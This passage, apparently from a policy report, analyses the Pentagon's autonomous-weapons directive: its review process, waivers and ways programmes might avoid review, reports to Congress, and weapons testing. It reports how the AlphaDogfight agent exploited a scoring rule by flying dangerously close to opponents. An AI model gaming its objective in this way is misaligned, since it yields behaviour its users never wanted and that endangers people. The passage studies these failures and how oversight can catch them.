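The 2023 text applies the AI Ethical Principles, which the secretary of defense adopted in February 2020, to weapons that use AI. The principles require AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. They are too general to test directly, so the directive requires the department's chief AI officer and the under secretary for research to formulate "concrete, testable requirements" for applying them.

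Some of the principles could expose specification errors that nobody wrote down. If engineers train a program to recognise hostile boats from images in which every fast boat is an attacker, the program may learn to treat speed as a sign of hostility. The "equitable" principle requires deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias, and "traceable" requires methods and data that people can audit. An audit of the images could reveal the problem before the weapon reaches a ship. The directive separately requires technologies and data sources that the relevant personnel can examine and explain, even in weapons without AI. Such an explanation of the missile criteria could have helped a Patriot crew.

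The "governable" principle is the most relevant to bad rules because it covers unintended consequences whether or not anything has malfunctioned. It requires AI that can "detect and avoid unintended consequences", and the ability to disengage or deactivate systems that show unintended behaviour. Someone must notice the behaviour before switching the weapon off. Noticing it is the harder part, and may happen only after the first wrong shot.

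Detecting unintended consequences in advance is harder. A gun can't detect a conflict between its speed rule and the captain's wishes without other information about what the captain wants. Engineers could add a camera and a program that recognises rescue markings, then have the gun prompt the sailor for a decision whenever a boat's speed suggests an attacker but its markings suggest a lifeboat. This would prevent the 36-knot shot, but only if someone had thought of lifeboats. The gun could instead prompt the sailor about any boat that looks unlike known attackers. That would catch more unforeseen cases, but the sailor would have to answer many more prompts, possibly during an attack.

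The principles wouldn't apply to the original gun at all, because comparing a radar reading with a fixed number isn't AI in any useful sense. Horowitz has stressed that autonomous weapons and AI are not the same thing. The requirement to be able to detect unintended consequences oddly covers only AI, though an ordinary written rule can be just as wrong. The principles' standing has also become less certain. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a later order requiring AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models implied that the department would reassess earlier restraints.

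### Human Rights Watch's objections and the replies

Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic called the 2023 text an inadequate response to the risks of autonomous weapons. They objected that the directive still doesn't explain what level of human judgment is appropriate or who decides. Horowitz later explained the requirement for human judgment as an informed human decision before the use of force. In one of his examples, a commander authorises an attack and a pilot launches a missile that uses AI to find its target. Nobody can recall the missile, but the commander and pilot have exercised judgment, as they would with an existing radar-guided missile.

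This explanation is clear, but it isn't in the directive, so another official could interpret the phrase differently. It also doesn't ensure that the commander knows what the missile's AI will count as a target. In the interview with Schneider, Horowitz said that the law of war and separate guidance on force keep humans involved on the battlefield, while the directive governs how the department develops and fields weapons. If so, the missing definition has less effect on whether a human makes the final decision, but engineers still need to know what "appropriate" judgment means to design a weapon that allows it.

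Human Rights Watch criticised the deletion of several references to "control", the word that many governments prefer to "judgment". But its example came from a passage in the 2012 text about "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties", such as hackers. The 2023 text still addresses interference by unauthorised parties, so the deletion seems to have removed little protection. A Pentagon official said the department had removed "control" for technical accuracy and because people kept asking how it differed from judgment.

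The objection to waivers is stronger. Scharre agrees that the waiver is effectively an "escape clause", and notes that any one of the reviewing officials can now request it. Human Rights Watch asked the department to limit waivers and make the reviews transparent. In 2019 a spokesperson said that no weapon had yet needed the senior review, but in January 2023 an official refused to comment on individual weapons. Horowitz told CSIS that approval by several of the most senior defense officials showed how seriously the department took safety. This supports having the review, but doesn't address the objection that it can be waived.

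The directive relies on existing rules for selling weapons abroad. Mary Wareham of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots complained to Breaking Defense that it does nothing to curb proliferation. Human Rights Watch added that the United States loses exclusive control over weapons once they leave the country. A rule that was tolerable before a sale can also be wrong for the buyer. If a foreign navy buys the gun for a strait where ferries travel at 40 knots, the 30-knot threshold will be wrong from the first day, and the directive's monitoring rules won't bind the buyer. The objection that the directive leaves out the CIA and the police is a fair criticism of American policy, but a Pentagon directive couldn't fix that.

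Horowitz replies more broadly that the military has every reason to get this right, because a weapon that isn't safe and predictable "doesn't work". He also argues that the review criteria are mostly common sense and restate what any weapon should already meet. The military does have this incentive, especially when the likely victims are friendly troops, but it doesn't help people notice an error they haven't thought of. The US Army had every reason not to shoot down allied jets when it went to war in 2003, but its criteria for classifying a target as a missile were still broad enough to include a Tornado jet.

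Human Rights Watch would prefer to ban autonomous weapons that target people or operate without meaningful human control, and to regulate the rest. A ban would rule out some of the weapons whose targets are hardest to describe correctly, such as one that must decide whether a person is a combatant. It would probably leave the warship's gun in service, because the gun targets boats and a sailor supervises it, and the navy would still need to find out that the gun's speed rule includes rescue boats.

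## The senior review, applied to a loitering munition

The warship's gun would probably never face the senior review, because it defends a crewed ship. The review is more likely to apply to a *loitering munition*, a drone that circles over an area until it has a target, then dives into the target and explodes. Suppose the US Army wants one with two modes. In video mode, an operator watches the drone's camera feed and picks a vehicle, and the drone steers itself into it. In hunting mode, the operator marks a square on a map, 10 kilometres on each side, and names a model of tank. The drone then searches the square and attacks the first tank of that model it finds, without further human approval.

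This drone is invented, but both modes have real counterparts. Operators largely piloted earlier versions of the American company AeroVironment's Switchblade 600, giving up control only for the final dive, according to Just Security. The drone's guidance could keep following a selected target if the data link failed. Hunting mode resembles a weapon that Horowitz described to Schneider, which flies to an area, runs each image through a classifier trained to recognise Russian tanks, and keeps looking until it finds one. An earlier example, the American Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System, would have searched a battlefield for tanks, missile launchers or people, but the programme ended in 2005 amid doubts about whether the weapon was reliable, controllable and legal, according to the physicist Mark Gubrud (2015).

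### Why hunting mode needs the review

The flow chart in the Department of Defense's 2023 text has four yes-or-no questions about a proposed weapon. If the answer to any of them is yes, the weapon needs only the ordinary approvals.

| Question | Video mode only | Both modes |
|---|---|---|
| Does an earlier senior approval cover the weapon, or is it only for semi-autonomous use? | Yes | No |
| Is it a supervised defence of crewed platforms or bases against sudden or massed attacks, aimed only at equipment? | No | No |
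| Is it a supervised defence of uncrewed vehicles, aimed only at equipment? | No | No |
| Does it use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment? | No | No |
| Result | Ordinary approvals | Senior review |

With video mode alone, the drone is semi-autonomous because a person selects the vehicle. If the Army adds hunting mode, the whole drone needs the review, even if crews plan to use video mode most of the time.

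A model of tank isn't a "specific target group" under the glossary, and limiting the search to one square doesn't obviously make it one, though the programme office might object that the operator selected the tanks of that model inside the square. The operator may have no idea whether the square contains twelve such tanks or none, so it is hard to argue that anyone selected them. *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) makes the same distinction. Someone who fires a homing missile knows which target it is supposed to hit, while someone who launches a loitering munition knows only what class of target it will look for and roughly where.

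The size of the square still matters. If scouts have just seen three tanks in a clearing and the operator marks only the clearing, the drone works much like a fire-and-forget missile. The directive doesn't give a maximum area, so officials have to decide how large the square can be before the drone is searching for its own targets rather than attacking ones the operator selected.

A larger area also gives the drone more opportunities to make a mistake. Suppose each square kilometre contains five vehicles that aren't targets, and the classifier mistakes 1 in 1,000 of them for the named tank. A missile whose seeker covers half a square kilometre scans two or three of these vehicles, so it has about a 1 in 400 chance of a false match. A drone that examined all 500 in the 100-square-kilometre area would have a 39 percent chance of at least one false match.

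Hunting mode can also go wrong when the classifier identifies the tank correctly. Suppose the operator names the T-72, a Soviet design that both Russia and Ukraine use, and some allied T-72s have moved into the square. The drone finds one of these and destroys it, as ordered. A better classifier wouldn't have saved the crew, because this is a specification error. The order named a model of tank when the commander wanted to hit the enemy's tanks.

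### The two approvals

Three officials must approve the drone before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding, which means making it available for operational use. Formal development starts at a decision point called Milestone B for a major programme, or after engineers have reviewed the preliminary design for a smaller one. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff sign both times. The third official comes from the research office for the first approval and the acquisition office for the second because, Scharre explains, the department split its old acquisition office into these two in 2018.

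| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Third official | Under secretary for research and engineering | Under secretary for acquisition and sustainment |
| Human judgment | The design allows for it | Demonstrations show that crews can exercise it |
| Limits on an engagement | The drone will stop or ask the operator if it can't stay within them | No separate check |
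| Risks to non-targets | The design and planned use account for them | No separate check |
| Safety and security | The design minimises failures | Protections are in place, along with monitoring |
| Testing | Plans exist | Tests cover realistic conditions and show that reprogramming is fast enough |
| Interface and training | No separate check | Crews can understand the controls and the drone's limits |
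| AI principles | Plans exist for following them | The drone's use will follow them |
| Legal review | Preliminary | Complete |

Each official has to approve the drone, so any one of them can block it. Horowitz calls the reviews a simple checklist, but checking that a design "accounts for risks to non-targets" could take five minutes or a month, and the directive doesn't prescribe a method.

The officials are most likely to catch the T-72 problem at the first approval, when they look at how the drone selects targets. Someone only has to ask whether allies also use T-72s. The Army could then confine hunting mode to areas without allied tanks, or require the operator to confirm attacks near allied positions. By the second approval, the officials rely more on test results. If every T-72 on the test range represents an enemy tank, the drone can pass the test by destroying all of them.

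A weapon that the department buys ready-made might skip the first review. The 2023 text requires both reviews for a weapon that the department will develop and then field, which suggests that a finished drone from a company's catalogue needs only the second. In that case, officials would not make the explicit check on target selection, which is part of the first review. They could still raise the subject when they consider human judgment or testing, but nothing on their list would prompt them to.

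### The working group

Under secretaries are unlikely to study a drone's targeting software themselves, so they depend heavily on their advisers. The 2023 text created the Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group to provide this advice. Its members represent the three under secretaries, the general counsel, the chief AI officer, the director of operational testing and four parts of the Joint Staff. The group supports the officials during both approvals and advises programme offices that ask whether a weapon needs the review or what problems the review might raise. Horowitz called it "essentially a clearing house" in remarks quoted in DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*.

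The group can't approve or reject a weapon, and it advises only on request about whether one needs the review. The armed services and combatant commands have no seats on it, although officers in a combatant command may be the most likely to know where allied T-72s are. The Joint Staff's planners might know too, but the directive doesn't require the group to consult anyone in the field.

### Modified weapons and waivers

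Suppose the officials approve the drone for hunting T-72s in open desert. If the Army later adds a second model of tank to its targets or sends the drone to wooded farmland, it changes the target set or the operating environment. Either change, if substantial, requires a new review with both approvals. The directive doesn't list a larger warhead among such changes, although it would do more damage if the drone struck the wrong target.

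In a war, the Army might not want to wait for the senior review, so it could ask one of the reviewing officials to request a waiver. A waiver requires an "urgent military need", but the directive doesn't define that term or limit how long a waiver lasts.

Under the 2012 text, the deputy secretary could waive every requirement of the review except the legal one, according to ICRAC's *US killer robot policy*, an article Gubrud wrote in 2013. The 2023 text doesn't state that exception. The change may matter less than it seems, because a waiver covers only the senior approvals and their criteria. It doesn't cover the rules on testing or the separate clause that makes the armed services responsible for legal reviews. The Army's lawyers would therefore probably still have to examine the drone, but the senior officials wouldn't have to confirm that the lawyers had done so.

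Keeping the legal review wouldn't protect the allied tank crew. Enemy tanks are lawful targets, so a lawyer could reasonably approve a weapon that attacks T-72s. The waiver would remove the check on risks to non-targets, where reviewers are most likely to ask whether the T-72s belong to an enemy or an ally.

### How a weapon can miss the review

The Army could also avoid the review without a waiver by buying the drone with hunting mode installed and ordering crews never to use it. The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons depends on intended use, and the Army could argue that nobody intends to use hunting mode. In Scharre's reading, however, any weapon with an autonomous mode needs the review.

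If a commander later wants to allow hunting mode, the directive requires the senior approvals first. But the commander can lift the ban on hunting mode in minutes, and the approvals would presumably take much longer, so a commander in battle would clearly be tempted to act without them.

Outsiders can have difficulty telling which mode a crew used. A 2021 UN report described the Turkish Kargu-2 drone being used in Libya against convoys and retreating forces without a data link to its operator. Some analysts concluded that the drone had been fully autonomous. Its manufacturer, STM, disputes this and says human operators carry out the drone's strikes.

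The 2023 text added a safeguard against mislabelling. Acquisition rules must require a record of why a weapon is exempt, before formal development and again before fielding. Scharre compares this to adding a box to check, since under the old process nobody had to ask whether a weapon needed the review. But the directive doesn't specify who should check the answer.

A very small software update could turn a semi-autonomous drone into an autonomous one. Suppose a drone with only video mode has three operating states: searching, waiting for the operator, and attacking. It can go from searching to waiting, but from waiting to attacking only after the operator picks a vehicle. If an update lets it go straight from searching to attacking whenever the classifier is confident enough, it no longer needs the operator. If engineers record these moves in a *state transition matrix*, with a 1 for each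 allowed move and a 0 for each forbidden one, the update would change a single 0 to a 1.

The directive covers this case because the update gives the drone an autonomous mode. Tests after a software change must identify any new operating states, and a change to the matrix may require operational testing of the whole system. The testers would have a good chance of noticing the new path to an attack, but someone in the Army would still have to recognise that this path makes the drone autonomous and submit it for approval.

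The senior review doesn't start until formal development, so laboratory work and experiments come before the first approval. Horowitz told reporters in 2023 that the directive does not cover the science and technology phase. That is a little too broad, because the directive applies to the "design" and "testing" of weapons. Breaking Defense gave the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft and the Navy's Sea Hunter ship as examples of projects that were still experimental at the time.

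This seems a reasonable place to start, since engineers have to try out ideas before officials can judge them. The danger is that an experimental drone ends up in a war. The definition of fielding mostly prevents this, because it covers prototypes that the military puts into operational use. A unit that took ten experimental drones into combat would need the second approval, although it might try to call the deployment an experiment.

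### Gubrud's objection

Gubrud argued in a 2013 article that the line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons was "fuzzy and broken". With a semi-autonomous weapon, the human only has to select the target, and the directive's 2012 text didn't explain what selecting involves, so a gesture or a spoken OK might be enough. Gubrud thought a "trivial modification", perhaps even a hack, could remove this last step. Gubrud also argued that fire-and-forget missiles are autonomous in practice once launched.

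Two years later, Gubrud developed the argument using the Long Range Anti-Ship Missile, which the Pentagon classified as semi-autonomous. As the missile approaches a ship, it compares radar and infrared signals with stored data and attacks if the match is good enough. Designers can't set the threshold at complete certainty, because the missile would then never attack. The missile therefore has to decide whether the ship is the one a distant human intended it to attack. Gubrud proposed calling any weapon autonomous if it operates without further human intervention, and then exempting specific existing types.

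Scharre and Horowitz replied that the definition should depend on what the human decides. They defined a semi-autonomous weapon as one meant to engage only targets that a human has decided to engage (reprinted in the Center for the Study of the Drone's *Autonomous Weapons at the UN*, 2015). Their example was the Wren, a German torpedo from the Second World War that ran straight for 400 metres, then listened for a ship's propeller and steered towards the noise. Submarine crews fired it at ships they had already found rather than sending it to search the ocean. If the Wren was autonomous, they argued, such weapons have existed for so long that the debate is "a lot of fuss for nothing". Gubrud answered that the debate was about the future.

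Both sides would presumably call hunting mode autonomous, but they disagree about cases like video mode after the link fails. Suppose an operator picks a lorry, the link drops, and the lorry disappears behind some trees. A similar lorry comes out the other side, and the drone hits it. On Scharre and Horowitz's definition, the drone is still semi-autonomous, because everyone intended it to hit the lorry the operator picked. On Gubrud's definition, it became autonomous once it no longer needed the operator.

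Gubrud's account describes the error better, since no human chose the lorry that the drone hit. But if the directive adopted Gubrud's definition without exemptions, almost every homing missile would need the senior review, including those that search a small area for a few seconds. The narrower the search, the fewer wrong targets a weapon can find, which is a good reason to treat homing missiles differently from loitering drones. The directive would draw this distinction more clearly if it set limits on area and time instead of relying so much on intention.

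### What the public knows about reviews

The Pentagon has not publicly named a weapon that went through the senior review. Its spokesperson said in March 2019 that none had needed it. Breaking Defense wrote that this could mean either that no proposed weapon had the features that trigger the review or that any that did had received waivers. Another possibility is that programme offices had classified their weapons as semi-autonomous. Horowitz confirmed in FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp* (2022) that no part of the department had yet triggered the complete review, so the process had apparently gone about ten years without running from start to finish.

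Officials became less open after the 2023 reissue. At a conference that August, a senior official told DefenseScoop that the department had "started that process" but that the details were classified. The official may have meant that a weapon was under review, or only that the new procedures were in use. In September, a spokesperson said the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon. By October, DefenseScoop was calling this silence a de facto standard.

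The silence coincided with Replicator, a plan Deputy Secretary Hicks announced in August 2023 to field thousands of cheap, expendable drones within two years. Bajak (2023), in *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*, reported that the programme aimed to keep pace with China and would probably force decisions about which AI the military could trust in weapons. A Pentagon spokeswoman would not tell Bajak whether the department was formally assessing any fully autonomous lethal weapon.

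Hicks said that Replicator's systems were "not synonymous" with autonomous weapons. She is correct under the directive, because unarmed drones fall outside it and armed ones are semi-autonomous if people select their targets. But selecting targets for thousands of drones takes many people. If an operator needs 30 seconds to pick a vehicle on video, 1,000 drones arriving within ten minutes would require 50 operators working without a break. A commander with five operators would have a strong reason to want hunting mode.

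Officials were still reluctant to discuss specific weapons in December 2024, according to DefenseScoop's *Congress to require rundown from DOD on approvals and deployments* (2024). As of July 2026, there were no known reports that the United States had authorised an offensive fully autonomous weapon, but also no direct official denial, according to Just Security. The publication said Project Whiplash, an effort to build autonomous armed jet skis, could eventually produce such a weapon.

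### Reports to Congress

Congress has passed requirements that could make the process less secret. The defence act for fiscal year 2024 requires the secretary to explain to the defence committees any change to the directive. Section 1066 of the 2025 act, reproduced in AGORA's database of AI laws as *Reports on approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapon systems*, goes further. Every year until the end of 2029, the secretary must list the lethal autonomous weapons that senior officials have approved, those that have received waivers, those still under review and those that failed to win approval, with dates for the approvals and waivers.

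The first report was due on 31 December 2025 and had to cover all earlier periods that the secretary considered relevant. It could therefore show whether any weapon had been through the review since 2012. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Policy on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), updated nearly three months after the deadline, describes the requirement but mentions no report. It isn't publicly clear whether the Pentagon delivered one. The report must be unclassified but may have a classified annex. The law requires the secretary to send it to the defence committees but doesn't require publication.

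Section 1061 of the 2026 act, which appears in AGORA's *Notification of waivers under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, requires the secretary to notify the committees within 30 days of a waiver. The notice must include the reason for the waiver, a description of the weapon and the waiver's expected duration. If the Army obtained a waiver for hunting mode, the drone could already be in use by the time the committees heard about it.

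Section 1061 also requires the list of waivers in the annual reports to include any waiver of a legal review under the directive. The 2012 text did not allow waiving a legal review. The new requirement suggests that Congress thought such a waiver could happen, though it doesn't give the deputy secretary power to grant one.

None of these lists has to describe how a weapon selects its targets. A report could name the drone and its approval date without revealing that it attacks any T-72 in its search area. A committee could ask for that information once it knew the drone existed. But if the Army classified the drone as semi-autonomous, with hunting mode installed and an order not to use it, the drone wouldn't have to appear on any list.

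## What testing can find: from simulated dogfights to the X-62A

Few weapons, if any, have been through the senior review, but the directive requires testing for every weapon it covers. The 2023 text adds that this applies however the department buys the weapon. For a weapon exempt from that review, testing may be the best chance to find a bad rule before anyone gets hurt, so it matters what the testers compare the weapon with.

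### What each test rule compares

Both texts call for "analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior", meaning behaviour that nobody designed and that appears only when a system interacts with its surroundings or with other systems. Suppose two warships guard the same strait. The first ship's gun fires on an attacker, nearby speedboats flee at 35 knots, and the second ship's gun fires on them. Both guns have followed the 30-knot rule, and testers would see the problem only in a trial with two guns and fleeing bystanders. This requirement comes close to what commanders want, but neither text explains how to look for behaviour that nobody anticipates.

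After a weapon's first operational test, any change to it requires new tests to confirm that "critical safety features have not been degraded". The 2012 text calls for a *regression test*, in which testers rerun earlier tests on the new software and look for differences from the previous version's results. If the old software fired on a rescue boat moving at 36 knots, the new software can pass by doing the same, and a version that did not fire might be flagged as a discrepancy.

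The 2012 text also requires this test to identify changes in the state transition matrix. In the matrix below, for the loitering munition with only video mode, 1 marks an allowed move and 0 a forbidden one.

| From | To searching | To waiting for the operator | To attacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Waiting for the operator | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Attacking | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Testers who compared this matrix with an updated one would immediately notice if the 0 in the top row, which means the drone can't attack without the operator, had become a 1. But the matrix doesn't record what prompts a move. Once the drone has a hunting mode, the top row is 1, 1, 1 whether it hunts tanks or buses. Lowering the gun's threshold from 30 knots to 25 wouldn't change its matrix either.

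The 2023 text loosened this rule slightly. The 2012 text required tests of every new operating state, while the 2023 text requires them "as directed by" the Pentagon's director of operational testing. Under both, the tests are meant to "characterize" how the weapon behaves in the new state. This means describing the behavior without comparing it with anything, though a commander who read the description might object to the behavior.

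The 2023 rule that AI be "robust according to design requirements" could even make a bad requirement more dangerous. Suppose the drone is required to recognise a T-72 in rain, in dust and under camouflage netting, and engineers improve the classifier until it passes. If allied T-72s are in the search area, the drone will now destroy them in those conditions too.

| Rule | What testers compare the weapon with | Could it expose the 30-knot rule? |
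|---|---|---|
| Analysis of emergent behaviour | What people expected | Yes, if the trial includes the right boats |
| Retesting after changes | The previous version | Probably not |
| Tests of new operating states | Nothing fixed | Only if someone objects to the results |
| AI "robust according to design requirements" | The specification | No |
| Realistic operational testing | What users anticipate | Yes, if the trial includes the right boats |

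### The AlphaDogfight trials

People found this kind of problem at several stages of Air Combat Evolution, a programme that DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, began in 2019. The programme aims to build pilots' trust in AI by having it dogfight, or fight other aircraft at close range. In its opening contest, AlphaDogfight, eight teams entered AI agents that flew simulated F-16s. DeMay, White and colleagues (2022) describe in *AlphaDogfight Trials* how they ran the contest at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory.

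Heron Systems, a small Maryland company, built the winning agent. On the last day, 20 August 2020, it beat Aurora's agent by 17 kills to 2 and Lockheed Martin's by 16 to 4. It then beat an experienced F-16 pilot, call sign Banger, 5 to 0. Banger lasted longest in the fifth fight, by manoeuvring hard to stay out of the agent's line of fire, but never fired a shot.

The agent won mainly through head-on gun attacks. According to the Center for Public Integrity's *Machine beats man in air combat simulations*, it turned straight at its opponent, fired, and swerved at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision. In training, American pilots normally may not face off directly or come within 500 feet of each other. The rule prevents accidents and is also useful in combat, where a pilot who blows up an enemy at very close range may fly into the debris.

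The contest's scoring helps to explain the tactic. Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, who built Lockheed Martin's agent, give the formula. There were no simulated bullets. An agent did damage whenever its opponent was inside a narrow cone in front of its nose, at a distance d of between 500 and 3,000 feet, and the damage per second was

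(3,000 − d) / 2,500.

The damage rate therefore rose from zero at 3,000 feet to its maximum at 500. If an agent closed on its opponent at a steady speed and kept its gun on target throughout, it would do 16 percent as much total damage by breaking off at 2,000 feet as by continuing to 500 feet. Breaking off at 1,000 feet would give 64 percent.

Flying closer than 500 feet did no further damage, but the scoring formula didn't penalise it. Two jets closing at 1,200 miles an hour cover the last 500 feet in under 0.3 seconds, so an agent that keeps firing until that distance has almost no time to turn away. The scoring made near-collisions predictable, though perhaps only in hindsight.

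Whether this was a specification error depends on what the agent was for. It did what the contest organisers asked, but it would be dangerous as a partner for human pilots because the score left out the risk of flying too close, which any squadron cares about. In a war, an air force might want an expendable drone that flies closer than a person would dare, although even a cheap drone is more useful if it avoids debris.

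The contest also gave the agents an unrealistic advantage by providing their opponent's exact position and speed with no sensor noise, which must have helped them aim. DeMay and colleagues acknowledge this. In DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020), the programme's manager said the AI won "in this limited environment".

The organisers knew that objectives can have unintended effects. Many agents learned by *reinforcement learning*, trying actions and favouring those that earned a numerical reward. An untrained agent almost never wins a dogfight, so developers often add smaller rewards for promising moves, such as pointing at the enemy. DeMay and colleagues warn that these rewards tend to encourage unintended behaviour, and preferred to train their own agents on a series of increasingly hard tasks. But the contest's final score favoured getting dangerously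 close to the enemy, so better training methods would not have been enough to prevent this behaviour.

### From simulation to a real jet

The next step was the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 that the Air Force Test Pilot School can program to handle like other aircraft. A safety pilot aboard can switch the AI off. AI agents first flew it in December 2022, against simulated opponents and with simulated weapons. The directive excludes unarmed aircraft, so it probably didn't govern these flights, but they provide one of the best public records of how the military tests a trained system.

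Some problems were found before take-off. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports that the agents had trained in billions of simulations, which had no rules against overloading the airframe. Engineers added such rules before the flights. Running more simulations may not reveal an overstressed wing if the simulations don't count it as a loss.

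The team also gave the agents what The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* describes as "safety trips", code that keeps the jet within its flight limits and away from the ground and other aircraft. Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World* lists two of the limits. The jet had to stay above 10,000 feet, ten times the minimum altitude in AlphaDogfight, and at least 1,000 feet from other aircraft. Shield AI, which had bought Heron Systems in 2021, expected its agents to win more than 90 percent of the fights they started in an offensive position and to die in fewer than 10 percent of those they started in a defensive one.

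The first flights revealed no major problems but some other differences from the simulated results, according to the programme's manager in DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). Shield AI writes that pilots in early flights found the AI too aggressive when closing in for a gunshot. The pass marks apparently hadn't caught this. The pilots suggested a rule of thumb that ties the closing speed to the distance from the target. Engineers built it into the training, and both accuracy and safety improved.

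In this example of validation, an experienced pilot thought the way the agent flew in simulation was wrong, even though it could exceed its required kill rate. The behaviour resembles what spectators had seen in 2020, although Shield AI doesn't say whether the two agents were related.

Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that by September 2023 the X-62A had made 21 test flights and the team had changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. That month it flew dogfights against crewed F-16s, starting with defensive manoeuvres and building up to nose-to-nose passes, in which the jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. The safety pilots never had to switch off the AI during the dogfights, and the team reported no violations of the training rules. Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world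 first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* (2024) reports that officials withheld the win-loss record on national security grounds.

The AI had become much safer to fly with than in AlphaDogfight, where aircraft passed within 100 feet of each other. This is good evidence that engineers can correct a bad objective once they know what is missing. But it provides little evidence about unintended engagements, because the only other aircraft in each fight was the opponent, so the agent never had to decide whom to attack. An agent that flies well and safely can still attack an ally if someone has described that ally to it as an enemy.

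Later tests gave the AI more realistic information. In April 2026, an agent flew 27 intercepts of a T-38 jet in eight flights, using live data from an infrared sensor, according to AVweb's *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts*. People had again chosen the target. Kohler writes in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* that a parallel programme that month tested stronger rules to keep autonomous aircraft within limits their users set.

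### A filter that enforces limits

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes tests on the X-62A of a program that enforces such limits with a mathematical guarantee. The program sits between the pilot, human or AI, and the jet's controls. It needs a model of how the aircraft flies, a backup manoeuvre such as returning to level flight, and a *safety function*, h, which is positive while the jet is within its limits and negative outside them.

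The program repeatedly predicts what would happen if it began the backup manoeuvre now. Suppose the jet is diving towards a floor of 10,000 feet and the backup manoeuvre is to pull up. If pulling up now would take the jet down to 10,500 feet before it levelled off, the margin is 500 feet. The program uses this margin to set a number, λ, between 0 and 1. At λ = 0, the pilot's commands pass through unchanged, and at λ = 1 the backup manoeuvre replaces them. In between, the program blends the two, so the pilot's control decreases gradually as the margin shrinks.

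A human pilot flew 14 test scenarios over five flights with the filter on, and in some of them tried to break limits on altitude, area or g-force. The filter kept the aircraft within the limits every time. Tests in which someone tries to cause a failure are more informative than the same number of ordinary flights.

The guarantee covers only the limits written into h, and it holds only as far as the model of the aircraft is accurate. If a planner draws the boundary around the wrong valley, the filter will keep the jet there. Still, this kind of filter could enforce the directive's limits on area even if the AI that chooses the manoeuvres is impossible to understand.

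### What a clean record proves

Suppose a weapon fails each trial with probability p. If the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate, the highest rate that still has a 5 percent chance of producing no failures. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is roughly 3/n when n is large.

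| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 21 | 13% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 60,000 | 0.005%, or 1 in 20,000 |

A system that completes 300 trials without a failure could still have a failure rate of about 1 in 100. The Patriot had two shootdowns in 41,000 friendly flights, or about 1 in 20,000. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 20,000 would take about 60,000 trials without a failure.

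Hefron, the programme manager, said pilots never had to take control from the AI in the X-62A's first 21 missions. That record is compatible with a true takeover rate of up to about 13 percent per mission. Even this figure is optimistic, because the calculation assumes that every mission tested the same system, and the engineers were reprogramming the agents almost daily. Being able to fix problems quickly was a strength of the programme, but it meant that each version had flown very little.

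Simulation can supply the missing trials. Shield AI's agents fight millions of simulated dogfights a day, and three million without a failure would give an upper bound of one in a million on the failure rate. That bound covers only failures that the simulation can represent and its scoring counts.

More trials don't help if the scoring is wrong. Suppose 1 in 200 boats in the strait is a friendly boat travelling faster than 30 knots. If testers grade the gun by the 30-knot rule, it passes every time it fires on one of these boats. If the captain grades it instead, the chance of finding the error within n boats is 1 − (199/200)^n.

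| Boats in the trial | Chance of finding the error if the rule is the standard | Chance if the captain is the judge |
|---|---|---|
| 100 in ordinary traffic | 0% | 39% |
| 300 in ordinary traffic | 0% | 78% |
| 600 in ordinary traffic | 0% | 95% |
| 1 lifeboat at 36 knots, sent on purpose | 0% | 100% |

The last row assumes that the captain recognises a lifeboat. One well-chosen trial is worth more than 600 ordinary ones.

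### How often the requirements are wrong

Problems with requirements cause a large share of serious software errors, at least in spacecraft. In *Analyzing Software Requirements Errors in Safety-Critical, Embedded Systems* (1993), the computer scientist Robyn Lutz classified 387 software errors that engineers had found while testing two NASA probes, Voyager and Galileo. The safety-related errors came most often from gaps between the documented requirements and what the spacecraft needed to work correctly, and from misunderstandings of how the software interacted with the rest of the system.

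Lutz studied errors found late, during integration and system testing. Programmers had probably already removed many simple coding errors, which makes requirements errors a larger share of those that remained. But errors that survive until late testing are the most likely to reach a finished weapon, so the result is still worrying.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argues more broadly in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that most accidents involving software come from flawed requirements, and that software can be perfectly reliable and still unsafe. One example is NASA's Mars Polar Lander, lost in 1999. Investigators concluded that the jolt of the landing legs unfolding had probably produced a false touchdown signal, and that the software had then shut off the engines while the lander was still in the air. The legs and sensors behaved normally, but the software's written requirements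 didn't include an instruction to ignore signals from that moment.

Neither author studied autonomous weapons, and a probe does not have to identify enemies. But "hostile boat" is, if anything, harder to specify than "touchdown", so there is little reason to expect weapons to do better.

### Starting from the harm

Engineers can also look for bad requirements before a test exposes them. The 2023 text requires appropriate system safety in accordance with Military Standard 882E, the department's standard method for finding and reducing hazards. The 2012 text didn't cite that standard. The 2023 requirement applies to every weapon the directive covers, including those exempt from the senior review.

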